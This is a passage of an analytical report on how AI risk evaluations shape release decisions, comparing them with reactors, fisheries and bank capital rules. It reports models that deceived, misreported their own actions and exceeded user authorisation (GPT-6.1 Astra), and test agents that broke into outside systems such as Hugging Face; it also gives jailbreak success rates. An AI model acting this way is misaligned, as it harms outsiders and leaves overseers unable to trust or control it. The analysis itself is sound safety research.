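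Anthropic could test Opus 4 against some capabilities it had described two months earlier as requiring more than ASL-3, but it hadn't described in detail the protections a model with those capabilities would need. The rewrite supports the critics' complaint fairly well, since Anthropic never finished defining the later levels and then withdrew the unconditional promise before those levels could constrain it.

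Anthropic was at least open about its reasons, and the new policy adds some requirements. Every three to six months, the company must publish a report on the overall risk from its models, and in some circumstances outside experts must review it. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it can still pause development when the policy doesn't require it. That freedom has some value, but outsiders can't tell in advance when Anthropic would use it.

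### Restricting a model that the policy allowed

In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview without making the model generally available. According to *Section 2*, hugobowne's notes on the card, the model had probably crossed the threshold for helping to make known chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic applied the corresponding protections. The model had not crossed the higher threshold for new kinds of weapon, and Anthropic considered the risk of catastrophe low in every area it assessed.

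So the policy did not prevent a release, but Anthropic instead offered the model to selected organisations for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the card that this decision did not come from the policy's requirements. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

Here measurement led Anthropic to restrict deployment based on an unwritten standard that was stricter than its written line. An unwritten standard can cover dangers that nobody thought of when drafting the policy. But rivals can't copy it, and outsiders can't check whether the company applies it to the next model.

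The outside evidence was also limited. METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested Mythos Preview before its announcement, but had so little time that hugobowne treats their results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best-documented public case of a written threshold affecting a release. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from its latest tests that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it disclosed this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and set up monitoring of the model's reasoning during all agentic use, including training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly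 slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

Further tests removed the doubt. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark in which models turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that too. Experts also tried it on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

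If the August announcement was precautionary, this sharper test might have let OpenAI drop its precautions. Instead, it confirmed that they were needed. OpenAI decided to release at the same time, because it had strengthened the safeguards in the intervening weeks and now believed that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The best figure for that improvement comes from OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks aimed at hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol, so the share that got past the model's own refusals fell nearly fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent. Someone who made ten independent attempts would still get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59 per cent of the time. They would also have to get past other safeguards, including classifiers that watch for misuse. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra refuses a broader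 range of requests from accounts that look risky.

Misuse of Astra could still be more dangerous than misuse of Sol, since a successful attacker gets a model that is much better at hacking. OpenAI did not publish an estimate that combines how often its safeguards fail with how much harm follows when they do.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got the most powerful hacking functions. Measurement therefore delayed Astra by some weeks and kept its most dangerous functions from most users, while mitigation made the rest of the release possible. In terms of a fixed line, OpenAI found that the model was above the line, reduced the risk until it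 judged the model to be below the line, and then released it.

### A model that OpenAI shelved

Later in September, OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

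It isn't clear whether that bar was fixed. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. If OpenAI requires each model to behave at least as well as the last, every safer model raises the bar for its successor. But Jain also described safety as involving trade-offs, which suggests OpenAI might have accepted a slightly worse result from a more useful model.

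Shelving an update also avoids less risk than withholding a new kind of system would, because people keep using the old version. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had a risk of 6 in 10,000 and the update had a risk of 9 in 10,000. By shelving the update, OpenAI would have avoided a risk of 3 in 10,000, not 9.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version. As with the repeated audits described earlier, the first model's failure is a reason to be somewhat more suspicious of the second, though a weaker one if OpenAI found and fixed the cause.

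OpenAI's GPT-6.2 release came with the highest danger ratings so far. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper everyday model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was also OpenAI's first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Nine months earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex had been below that level. In response, OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters, and it released both models to paying ChatGPT users and developers.

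The first Critical model led to weeks of delay and a staged launch in September. By November, OpenAI was releasing a Critical model as an everyday assistant at a quarter of Astra's price. This fits the earlier point that a working mitigation can raise total risk by allowing more releases, since one set of safeguards can bring several Critical models under the line.

The change could also be due to habit. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, warns that everyone learns to ignore worrying results if they don't affect deployment. If a model looks alarming in tests, goes on sale and causes no obvious harm, opponents of regulation can cite it when the next alarming result appears. Leicht was writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, and thought that test results had no tangible effect on release decisions. Since then, test results have delayed at least one release and stopped another. His proposed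 remedy still seems sensible. He wants somebody to turn each set of results into an explicit recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", so that others can later see who was right.

### Clear results

A clear result usually changes little that outsiders can see. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, because it was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and had not dramatically sped up progress. Anthropic treated it as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new kinds, rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, and then released the model.

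Anthropic would presumably have released Opus 5 even without these findings. But if it had been unable to rule out that the model had reached the higher biological threshold, a precautionary approach would have called for broader protections. A developer with a clear result can therefore deploy with fewer protections than one with an inconclusive result, even though it doesn't remove any existing protections.

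Clear results have not lasted long. Anthropic could not rule out for Opus 4 what it had ruled out for Sonnet 3.7, and the same happened to OpenAI when GPT-5.3-Codex followed GPT-5.2-Codex. METR's review of Anthropic's July models cast some doubt on Opus 5's automated research result from the start.

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Opus 5 as very low partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. Relying on such a comparison is reasonable for one new model, and it saves effort that staff can spend on riskier models. But it carries over any error in the earlier estimate, and small increases can add up over successive models. If each new model is 10 per cent riskier than the last, and tests can't detect so small a difference, the risk more than doubles after eight models even though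 no comparison shows an increase.

### When testing does the harm

Measuring an AI system's risk doesn't change the system, but it can still harm others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week later. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

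OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and believes they would have prevented the break-in. This implies that the agents were running without them. To learn the most a model can do, evaluators have to switch off its safeguards and encourage it to attack. This is also when the model is most dangerous to anyone outside the test.

Free Press Journal reports that another OpenAI model accessed a database belonging to Australia's health system. Bloomberg describes a series of such incidents, in which test versions of OpenAI and Anthropic models got into other organisations' online platforms.

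Harm done in testing counts towards the risk taken, so it affects whether a test is worth running. In the earlier case where one system in ten is dangerous, a perfect test lowered the risk taken from 1.09 to 0.09 per cent. The test would still reduce the total as long as its own chance of causing the catastrophe was below 1 per cent. When three systems in ten are dangerous and the developer would release nothing without a test, any harm from testing adds to the total. The incidents of 2026 were break-ins, not catastrophes, so they don't come close to cancelling the value of testing. But the most dangerous systems most need testing, so the harm from testing is likely to grow.

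After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks. It also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately. OpenAI reported that the tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A large training run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August.

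In late September, OpenAI announced another pause, this time in training its top models on tasks with external tools. It had resumed by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access. These pauses arguably stopped more work than the Critical finding, which stopped only internal uses of Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements. But accidents led to the pauses, and none of the companies had designed a threshold to trigger them.

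OpenAI also learned from the break-in. Its staff used the incident to design the test with planted targets described earlier, and they isolated their test environments more strongly. But a real attack on outsiders is a poor way to find out that a model will attack them, and OpenAI suffered only part of the harm.

### Limits of the record

Two companies made all these decisions over about eighteen months, and they also supplied most of the evidence. They chose which tests to run and which results to publish. Some of their claims are hard for outsiders to check. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI for not stating clearly whether it had put its High security controls in place, and adds that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside" anyway.

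Outside reviewers help, but they depend on what a company shows them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. For the review, Anthropic gave METR a private document with an internal review of the report and some results of its monitoring for faster AI research. This let METR test Anthropic's reasoning better than the public could, but METR had no similar way to discover evidence that Anthropic hadn't collected.

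Because companies disclose selectively, measurement probably looks more restrictive than it is. A company that delays a model for safety has good reason to announce it, and customers would notice the delay anyway. But if staff relaxed a filter because a new test looked reassuring, there might be no public record. The absence of any recorded case is therefore only weak evidence that developers don't do this.

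Nobody recorded what the developers would have done without the tests, either. Anthropic had expected since Sonnet 3.7 that it might soon need ASL-3 protections, so it might have introduced them around the time of Opus 4 whatever that model's results. OpenAI was already tightening security after the Hugging Face break-in when it found that Astra might be Critical, so some of the delay would probably have happened anyway. GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case of tests changing a decision, because OpenAI had a launch planned and gave the test results as its reason for cancelling it. But the model misreported its own work and exceeded its instructions, which also made it a worse product, and OpenAI might have held it back for that reason alone.

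## What happened in other fields when measurement improved under a fixed limit?

Reactors, fisheries and banks have operated under fixed limits for much longer than AI developers have. In each field, the way people measure risk has changed while the limit stayed roughly the same. These histories show how people use a new estimate when they want to operate closer to the limit.

### Reactors

A US reactor's licence caps the heat its core may produce. The owner must also show by calculation that the emergency cooling would cope if the reactor suddenly lost its coolant. From 1974, regulators required owners to assume in this calculation that the reactor was running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, in case the instruments were reading low.

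The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, later searched the record of the original hearings for the reasoning behind the 2 per cent margin and found none. In *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), it concluded that the margin was meant only to cover errors in measuring power.

Operators calculate a core's heat output largely from the flow and temperature of the water that feeds it. They traditionally measured the flow with a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe where the pressure drops. By the late 1990s they could buy ultrasonic meters that were expected to have a smaller error. The NRC allowed one plant, Comanche Peak, to use a smaller margin in 1999, and in June 2000 it changed the rule for every reactor. An owner that demonstrated a smaller measurement error could assume a correspondingly lower power in its calculation, down to 100 per cent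 of the licensed level.

In an example from NRC (2007), a reactor owner who reduces the measurement error to 0.5 per cent can raise the licensed power by 1.5 per cent. A reactor licensed for 3,000 megawatts of heat would go up to 3,045. Before the change, the owner checked the emergency cooling at 102 per cent of 3,000 megawatts, which is 3,060. Afterwards, the owner checks it at 100.5 per cent of 3,045, which is also 3,060. The safety calculation uses the same power as before, and the owner has used the whole improvement in measurement to raise output.

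The industry calls this a "measurement uncertainty recapture" uprate. NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* lists 73 of them between 1999 and 2021, none larger than 1.7 per cent. They cover 69 reactors, because four reactors got two each. Another four reactors got one as part of a larger increase.

Fidlow (2026), in *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities*, puts the total gain from the 73 uprates at 3,456 megawatts of heat, or about 1,151 megawatts of electricity. That is roughly the output of one large reactor. These uprates cost around $1,400 per kilowatt, less than half as much as the next size up, because they need little new equipment. NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* shows ten more applications due by 2030. Like the racing drivers discussed earlier, reactor owners move slightly closer to the limit because doing so is worth money to them.

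The industry's trade body argued in 2000 that better meters would improve safety, because a reactor would be less likely to exceed the power assumed in the calculation. The NRC didn't accept this argument for cases where an owner had used the better meter to raise power. It thought the overall safety margin might well shrink in those cases, though probably only slightly.

The NRC had fairly good reasons for accepting this. It expected a 1 per cent rise in power to raise the peak accident temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel by about 15°F, so a 1.5 per cent uprate would add a little over 20°F. Experiments since 1974 had shown that the other assumptions in the required calculation overstated that temperature by hundreds of degrees, so the NRC could give up part of one margin knowing roughly how large the others were.

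### The meter that read low

One of the new meters, Crossflow, was less accurate than its makers claimed. The Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois started using it on their four reactors in 1999. Venturis get dirty and can then overstate the flow, which makes operators hold a reactor below its licensed power. The plants used the ultrasonic meter to correct for this, not to seek an uprate, and the NRC did not review this use.

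NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) describes how the error came to light. Some of the meters gave abnormal signals, and at one Byron reactor the measured total flow didn't match the sum of the flows in the four pipes. The NRC learned of the doubts in late 2002. After further tests, the owner concluded that the meters could be reading low, which would let the reactors run above their licensed power. In August 2003 it took the meters out of service on three of the four reactors. The fourth reactor's meters had tested well, but the owner later removed those too.

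By then, 30 US reactors were using Crossflow, 13 of them for uprates. According to NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007), a staff note, the meter had led to excess power at six plants. In September 2007, seven and a half years after approving the design, the NRC suspended its approval for new uses. Its main objection was that the maker had calibrated the meter in a laboratory and assumed that the result would hold in a working plant. (A rival ultrasonic meter passed the same re-examination.)

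Some plants had run up to a few per cent over their licensed power, matching or exceeding the original 2 per cent margin. The NRC still judged the safety significance low, again because of the other margins. Those margins may shrink. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its licensing rules, which its chairman said would strip out "unnecessary conservatism". If regulators trim several margins at once, there will be less left to absorb the next metering error.

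An owner presumably has more reason to investigate a meter that reads high, which costs the plant money every day, than one that reads low, which gives it free output. Even if a meter is equally likely to err in either direction, the errors that last for years will therefore tend to be the dangerous low readings. AI developers have a similar incentive to leave alone a test that understates risk.

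Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska, avoided the problem. The NRC approved a 1.6 per cent increase in the plant's power limit in January 2004, but before the plant used the increase, the meter's supplier warned that the meter might not be accurate enough. The owner asked to return to the old limit, which was back in place by May.

### Fisheries

Ralston and Punt explain in *Some aspects of scientific uncertainty in west coast stock assessments* that since 2006, US law has required the scientific committees that advise regional fishery councils to allow for scientific uncertainty when they recommend a catch. The committees start from the overfishing limit, an estimate of the largest catch that would not count as overfishing, and recommend a smaller "acceptable biological catch". On the Pacific coast, the gap between the two depends on how uncertain the estimate is.

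Under the method known as P* ("P-star"), managers choose P*, the chance they will accept that the catch exceeds the true overfishing limit. If errors are lognormal, as in the earlier calculation of safety margins, then

acceptable catch = estimated limit × exp(−*z*σ)

where σ is the standard error of the estimate's natural logarithm and *z* depends on P*. At a P* of 0.40, *z* is about 0.253.

Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, compared successive assessments of each of the best-studied Pacific stocks and estimated a σ of 0.36. At that value, the formula reduces the catch by 9 per cent. Managers doubled σ to 0.72 for stocks with less data, which reduces the catch by 17 per cent, and quadrupled it to 1.44 for those with the least data. If research halves σ from 0.72 to 0.36 and the central estimate is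 still 1,000 tonnes, boats can land 913 tonnes instead of 833.

| σ | Acceptable catch (estimated limit of 1,000 tonnes) | Chance of exceeding the true limit | Chance of exceeding it by more than half | Average catch as a share of the true limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 913 tonnes | 40% | 8% | 97% |
| 0.72 | 833 tonnes | 40% | 21% | 108% |
| 1.44 | 694 tonnes | 40% | 30% | 196% |

*The last two columns follow from the lognormal assumption.*

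As with the reactors, better measurement lets people take more, in this case a larger catch. But the average pressure on the fish, relative to what they can really bear, goes down, as the last column shows. In the earlier AI example, where a developer had to be 95 per cent sure that it was under its line, more accurate estimates usually raised the expected risk.

The difference comes from how cautious the rule is. A P* of 0.40 leaves only a thin buffer, so when the estimate is poor, most of the danger comes from stocks that are much smaller than anyone thought. Better measurement removes those overestimates, which lowers the risk more than the extra catch raises it. A stricter rule already protects against most of them, so better measurement mainly shrinks the buffer and allows more catch.

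Ralston and colleagues mention a US rule for marine mammals that starts from the 20th percentile of the latest population estimate. If a fishery used that percentile, halving σ from 0.72 to 0.36 would raise the average catch from 71 to 79 per cent of the true limit. For any such rule, better measurement lowers the average pressure when σ is greater than *z* and raises it when σ is smaller.

Measuring the errors can also make the buffer bigger. *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019) points out that the method behind 0.36 counts only errors in the estimated size of the stock, which can understate the uncertainty in the overfishing limit. The paper instead compares the overfishing limits that different assessments of the same stock would project. If this raised σ from 0.36 to 0.5, the cut in catch would grow from 9 to 12 per cent. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers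 for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* describes such research as a way to find the minimum buffer size, and notes that this could allow more catch.

The Pacific council also guards against false precision. According to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026), the default values of σ are lower limits, so the buffer doesn't shrink when an assessment's own statistics imply less uncertainty than the default. Assessments that rest on one model often look more precise than they are, because their uncertainty estimates leave out the chance that the model is wrong.

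A smaller buffer for scientific uncertainty doesn't always allow a larger catch. For Pacific sardine in 2025–26, NMFS (2025), the federal fisheries agency, set an overfishing limit of 4,645 tonnes and an acceptable catch of 3,957 tonnes, about 15 per cent lower. But it set the actual catch limit at 2,200 tonnes, in a rule meant partly to rebuild the stock. Because that lower limit was the binding one, raising the acceptable catch wouldn't by itself have let anyone catch more.

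### Banks that measure their own risk

In banking, the people who estimate risk gain when the estimate is low. International rules require a bank to fund itself partly with its owners' capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Basel II rules required capital of at least 8 per cent of the bank's assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. A bank with €8 billion of capital could therefore hold €100 billion of loans if their average risk weight was 100 per cent, or €125 billion if it was 80 per cent.

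Regulators used to assign these weights by broad category. Basel II left the 8 per cent unchanged but let large banks calculate the weights from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default, subject to a supervisor's approval. The estimates were meant to track risk more closely, so that risky loans would need more capital and safe ones less.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested this with German loan records in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks that adopted the new system from 2007 moved their loans to it in stages, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others still under the standard weights. Many firms also borrowed from several banks, which let the researchers compare loans to the same firm under both systems.

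Loans under the banks' own models had lower estimated default rates and lower risk weights than other loans, yet more of them defaulted. In an earlier working-paper version, Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. The underestimation was concentrated in the loans where a low estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold. The financial crisis can't easily explain that pattern, though it would have pushed defaults above almost anyone's forecast.

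The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests their lending staff recognised the extra risk even though the figures for the regulator didn't show it. The published study found more underreporting at banks that stood to gain more from it. Large banks that adopted the models needed less capital and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that kept the standard weights. In AI terms, estimated risk fell while true risk rose, and the institutions with the optimistic estimates grew.

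In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found a similar pattern in banks' trading, where errors show up much faster. They used value at risk, the daily loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. The bank reports this figure, and the capital it needs for its trading depends on it. Anyone with the daily results can count how often losses exceed the reported figure.

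When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported figure substantially more often in the next quarter. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading operations and during stress across the financial system. A bank that has just lost money may be facing more volatile markets, which would make such losses more frequent without any dishonesty. To test whether dishonesty played a part, Begley and colleagues used a jump in the rules that changes how much a bank gains by underreporting, and the results again suggested that banks underreported to save capital. The reports were therefore least reliable when banks were weakest and regulators most needed them.

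Regulators penalised underreporting. Under the rules of the time, a bank held roughly three times its reported figure as capital. The multiplier rose to 3.4 if losses exceeded the figure on five of the year's 250 trading days, and to 4 at ten or more. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that reports 80 per cent of the correct figure should expect losses to exceed its reported figure on about eight days a year, which raises the multiplier to 3.75. Since 0.8 × 3.75 = 3, the bank needs as much capital as an honest one.

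But the penalty comes only after the exceptions, so the bank holds less capital in the meantime. It is also too small to offset the gain from severe underreporting. A bank that reports 60 per cent of the correct figure should expect about 20 exceptions a year. Because the multiplier stops at 4, it would still need a fifth less capital than an honest bank unless its supervisor rejected the model. A bank that underreports by 10 per cent has a slightly better than even chance of having fewer than five exceptions and avoiding the penalty.

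### How AI compares

| Field | Who measures | How errors come to light | Who enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | The owner, with a supplier's meter | Readings that disagree, sometimes after years | The NRC, through the licence |
| Fisheries | Scientists who advise the managers | Later assessments of the same stock | Federal fisheries managers, through catch limits |
| Bank loans | The bank, with a model its supervisor approves | Defaults, over a year or more | Bank supervisors |
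| Bank trading | The bank, with a model its supervisor approves | Daily losses | Bank supervisors, through the multiplier |
| Catastrophic AI risk | Mostly the developer, with some outside evaluators | Possibly only through a catastrophe | Mostly the developer |

Better measurement should increase output in AI too, because the effect doesn't depend on anyone finding errors. It requires only a margin that shrinks as estimates improve and a party that wants to use the room this frees up. The European Commission's code has such a margin, and developers want to release more capable systems. The effect doesn't require cheating either, since the reactor owners and fishing crews were following the rules.

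How much that matters depends on the size of the step. A perfect meter would let a reactor raise its power by only 2 per cent, and the NRC knew roughly how each per cent affected the fuel. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk may be wrong by a factor of ten, so a developer that halves its error could justify a much larger step. Nobody has measured the other safeguards around AI systems as the NRC measured the assumptions in its cooling calculation, so it is hard to say whether they would compensate for a mistake.

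The banking results also apply to AI, probably more strongly. German banks' estimates were too low even though supervisors had approved their models and the estimates could be checked against defaults every year. AI developers have a similar motive to underestimate risk, less outside review and almost no data on catastrophes to check their estimates against. But staff at the banks studied could choose models and assumptions knowing how they would affect capital. An AI developer that doesn't know which evaluation will produce a low estimate is less able to do this, though it can still be slow to look for evidence of high risk.

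Separating the measurer from the person who benefits seems to help, even without catastrophes to learn from. Fishery scientists can be badly wrong about a stock, but they don't earn more when they overestimate it. The NRC traced the cases of excess power with Crossflow to plants that had installed the meter without NRC review. Review can still miss problems. All 13 uprates that relied on Crossflow had gone through the NRC, but NRC staff concede in their note that the reviews from 2000 had not dealt adequately with how water flows through the meter.

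A regulator could easily copy the fishery's lower limit on σ by requiring every developer to assume, say, at least a threefold error in its estimate of catastrophic risk, however accurate its evaluations appeared. Better evaluations would still change the central estimate, but they couldn't shrink the margin below a fixed minimum. A developer whose estimates really were more accurate than that would have to keep a larger margin than it needed.

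Choosing the right number is harder. Ralston and colleagues could estimate 0.36 because scientists had assessed the same stocks repeatedly, and even then they left out some of the error. Assessors of AI systems could also compare successive estimates for the same model, but that wouldn't reveal an error common to all the estimates. Catches and surveys eventually contradict a bad assessment of a fish stock, but there may be no comparable evidence against a bad risk estimate for a model that has never had the opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

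The trading rules depend even more on frequent feedback. Suppose a bank understates its chance of a large daily loss fivefold, so that losses exceed its figure on 5 per cent of days instead of 1 per cent. The chance of fewer than five such days in a year would be less than 1 per cent. The AI developer in the earlier example, which also understated its risk fivefold, had a 61 per cent chance of making 100 releases without a catastrophe. A penalty based on the number of such days can therefore work reasonably well for the bank, but a penalty based on past catastrophes would usually come too late or never for the developer.

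Bank-style checks could still work for AI failures that happen often. A regulator could require developers to publish forecasts of common misbehaviour before each release, like those of Williams and colleagues, and count the misses afterwards. This would show whether a developer tends to underestimate failures it can observe. A developer with a poor record would have a weak case for a thin margin on catastrophic failures. A good record would be weaker evidence, because it would reveal little about rare failures.

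## Which kind of work lowers risk more?

Publishing forecasts of AI misbehaviour wouldn't by itself make any system safer. Someone with a year to spend on AI safety has to choose between improving those forecasts and making systems safer. People who write about AI risk disagree about which does more good, and some think the wrong choice can do harm.

### Problems that leaders can't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI while it looks unsolved. Dai's examples of problems that are legible to most companies include models that help terrorists build bioweapons and models that express a wish for human extinction. A problem is *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy an AI without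 solving it.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has little or even negative value. Solving one removes a reason to wait, so very powerful AI arrives sooner and researchers have less time for the problems nobody in charge has noticed. Making an illegible problem legible, which this report counts as a form of measurement, doesn't have this drawback, and Dai considers it "almost as good as solving it".

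Suppose a system has a visible problem that adds 15 in 10,000 to its risk and a hidden one that adds 30. The deployment line is at 10, and the developer's estimate includes only the problems it knows about.

| Work done | Estimated risk | True risk | Decision | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 45 | Withhold | 0 |
| Solve the visible problem | 0 | 30 | Release | 30 |
| Solve the visible problem and reveal the hidden one | 30 | 30 | Withhold | 0 |
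| Solve both | 0 | 0 | Release | 0 |

*All figures are chances in 10,000.*

Revealing the hidden problem and solving it both reduce the risk taken to zero. Revealing it is only "almost" as good because people can't use the system until somebody solves the problem.

The table overstates the harm of solving the visible problem, because if one researcher doesn't solve it, another probably will later. Solving it sooner does harm by leaving less time to solve the hidden problem before release. If researchers have a 5 per cent chance each year of solving the hidden problem, releasing the system two years earlier removes about a 10 per cent chance of solving it in time. That adds about 3 in 10,000 to the expected risk, rather than 30 in 10,000.

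Dai ranks making illegible problems legible above working on them directly. A solution is unlikely to reach deployed systems if the people in charge don't see why they need it. Once they do, further work on the problem can become harmful if other problems remain illegible. Dai therefore thinks researchers should be ready to change direction when their problem becomes widely understood, even though they will have institutional and career incentives to carry on.

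In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) also suggests evaluations as a way around compensation, for cases where a developer thinks a given level of capability is safer than it is. This fits the earlier result that a developer who underestimates risk fivefold ends up with five times the risk its line allows, however much safety work anyone does. Trammell allows that evaluations may backfire too, but for different reasons.

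A commenter on his post proposed a related use of measurement, which is to show people when a mitigation has achieved much less than they believe. The earlier example shows how useful this could be, since the developer thought its filter had removed 90 per cent of the risk when it had only halved it.

### Whether anyone would stop

Dai's argument depends on leaders holding back when they can see an unsolved problem. One commenter on Dai's post called this the "halt assumption" and doubted it, because alignment problems were plainly unsolved and yet nobody powerful was moving to halt development. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company.

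Another commenter expected competition to push leaders into deploying a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic problems. A third pointed out that software companies have rushed releases ever since they could fix their products remotely, and that AI assistants can be fixed the same way.

Let *h* be the chance that the developer withholds a system when its estimate is over the line. In the example, a risk of 30 remains from the hidden problem after the visible one is solved. Solving the hidden problem removes all 30, while revealing it removes an expected 30*h*, so revealing it is worth *h* times as much as solving it. Revealing is therefore "almost as good" as solving only if *h* is close to 1.

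The case against solving visible problems also weakens as *h* falls. If nobody does any work, there is a 1 − *h* probability that the developer releases the system with both problems, so the expected risk is 45(1 − *h*). If somebody solves the visible problem, the risk is 30. Solving it therefore increases the expected risk only if *h* is above one third, and even then mainly by bringing the release forward.

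Dai replied that the argument still works if it is about problems likely to delay deployment rather than "legible" ones. That is correct, but the revised argument covers far fewer problems, because solving a problem can hasten a release only if the problem was delaying it.

A commenter who defended legible work illustrated this with Carlsmith's move to Anthropic to work on alignment, which had made Dai uneasy and was part of the reason he wrote the post. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic or anyone else would slow down because of a poor model spec, the document that sets out how a company wants its models to behave. Without Carlsmith's work, the commenter argued, the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

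That discussion took place in late 2025, before OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra over its hacking ability and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its honesty. Companies evidently do stop for some visible problems. GPT-6 Astra's release also followed Dai's pattern, since OpenAI went ahead once it thought its safeguards against hacking were good enough. But OpenAI released the model knowing that its reasoning was much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. So *h* seems to vary greatly between problems, and a researcher who wants to reveal a danger should ask whether companies would stop for it.

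Dai isn't confident that revealing problems will work either. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists those he has tried to explain over the years, including the difficulty of winning an AI race while observing safety constraints and the chance that AI will help attackers more than defenders. After writing the list, he found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about making every problem clear to the people who matter. One hope is that future AI advisers could understand them, but that would require AI to be good at philosophy, itself a problem he thinks most people overlook.

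A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* thought persuasion would fail because of the profit motive. The commenter said that many leaders, investors and early employees of AI companies started out very concerned about safety, and that the companies are now racing at full speed. If that is right, these people didn't lack information about the danger, and more information may not slow them down.

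### Solving a problem can reveal it

Dai treats problems as either legible or illegible for simplicity, but acknowledges a spectrum. The middle of that spectrum matters because working on a half-understood problem is often a good way to make other people understand it. Another commenter on his post gave the example of research on resisting jailbreaks. If defences keep failing, the researchers will have measured the risk instead of reducing it, and their results are an argument for more cautious policy.

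Visible problems are also easier to work on. Once researchers can reproduce a fault in a small model, they can test one remedy after another. The defender of work on model specs therefore thought that safety research is probably most valuable just before AI becomes dangerously capable, when the dangers are easiest to demonstrate. Dai had compared the two kinds of work as if they were equally tractable, but work on visible problems is usually easier.

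Dai raises another objection, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people sometimes have to solve a legible problem before they can make progress on a less legible one. Training today's models on human feedback, for example, might build the knowledge needed to align systems that people can't easily supervise. Dai would ask Christiano whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

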